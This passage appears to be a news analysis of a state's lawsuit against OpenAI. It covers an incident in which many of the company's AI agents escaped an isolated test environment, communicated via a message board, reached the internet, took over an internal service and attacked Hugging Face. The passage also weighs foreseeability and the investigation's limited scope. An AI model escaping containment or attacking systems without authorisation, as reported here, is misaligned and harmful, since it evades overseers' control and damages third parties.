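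In the state's favour, OpenAI's staff had seen agents use a message board and reach the internet weeks earlier. By 5 July the company knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. It then ran another test of the same kind without using monitoring tools it already had. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response" and that the incident "should never have occurred".

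In OpenAI's favour, it had tested the isolated environment, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown weaknesses. Before restarting, it had also repaired the weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation, so it had no earlier example to learn from.

By 7 July, OpenAI could probably have foreseen that its agents would try to communicate and reach the internet again. It would have been much harder to predict that hundreds of them would attack Hugging Face in particular. Liability may therefore depend heavily on how specifically a court thinks the company had to foresee the harm.

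A suit against OpenAI treats the company as a single defendant, so the state could win without anyone establishing which team should have acted. The outside investigation didn't establish this either. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, nearly all about the agents, and had excluded the company's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators said they had disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions.

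The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to keep records of such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst of them. METR is mainly interested in why the models misbehaved. Investigating the people involved would require different evidence, starting with what the on-call staff knew on 27 June, whom they told, and whether they thought they were allowed to stop the run.
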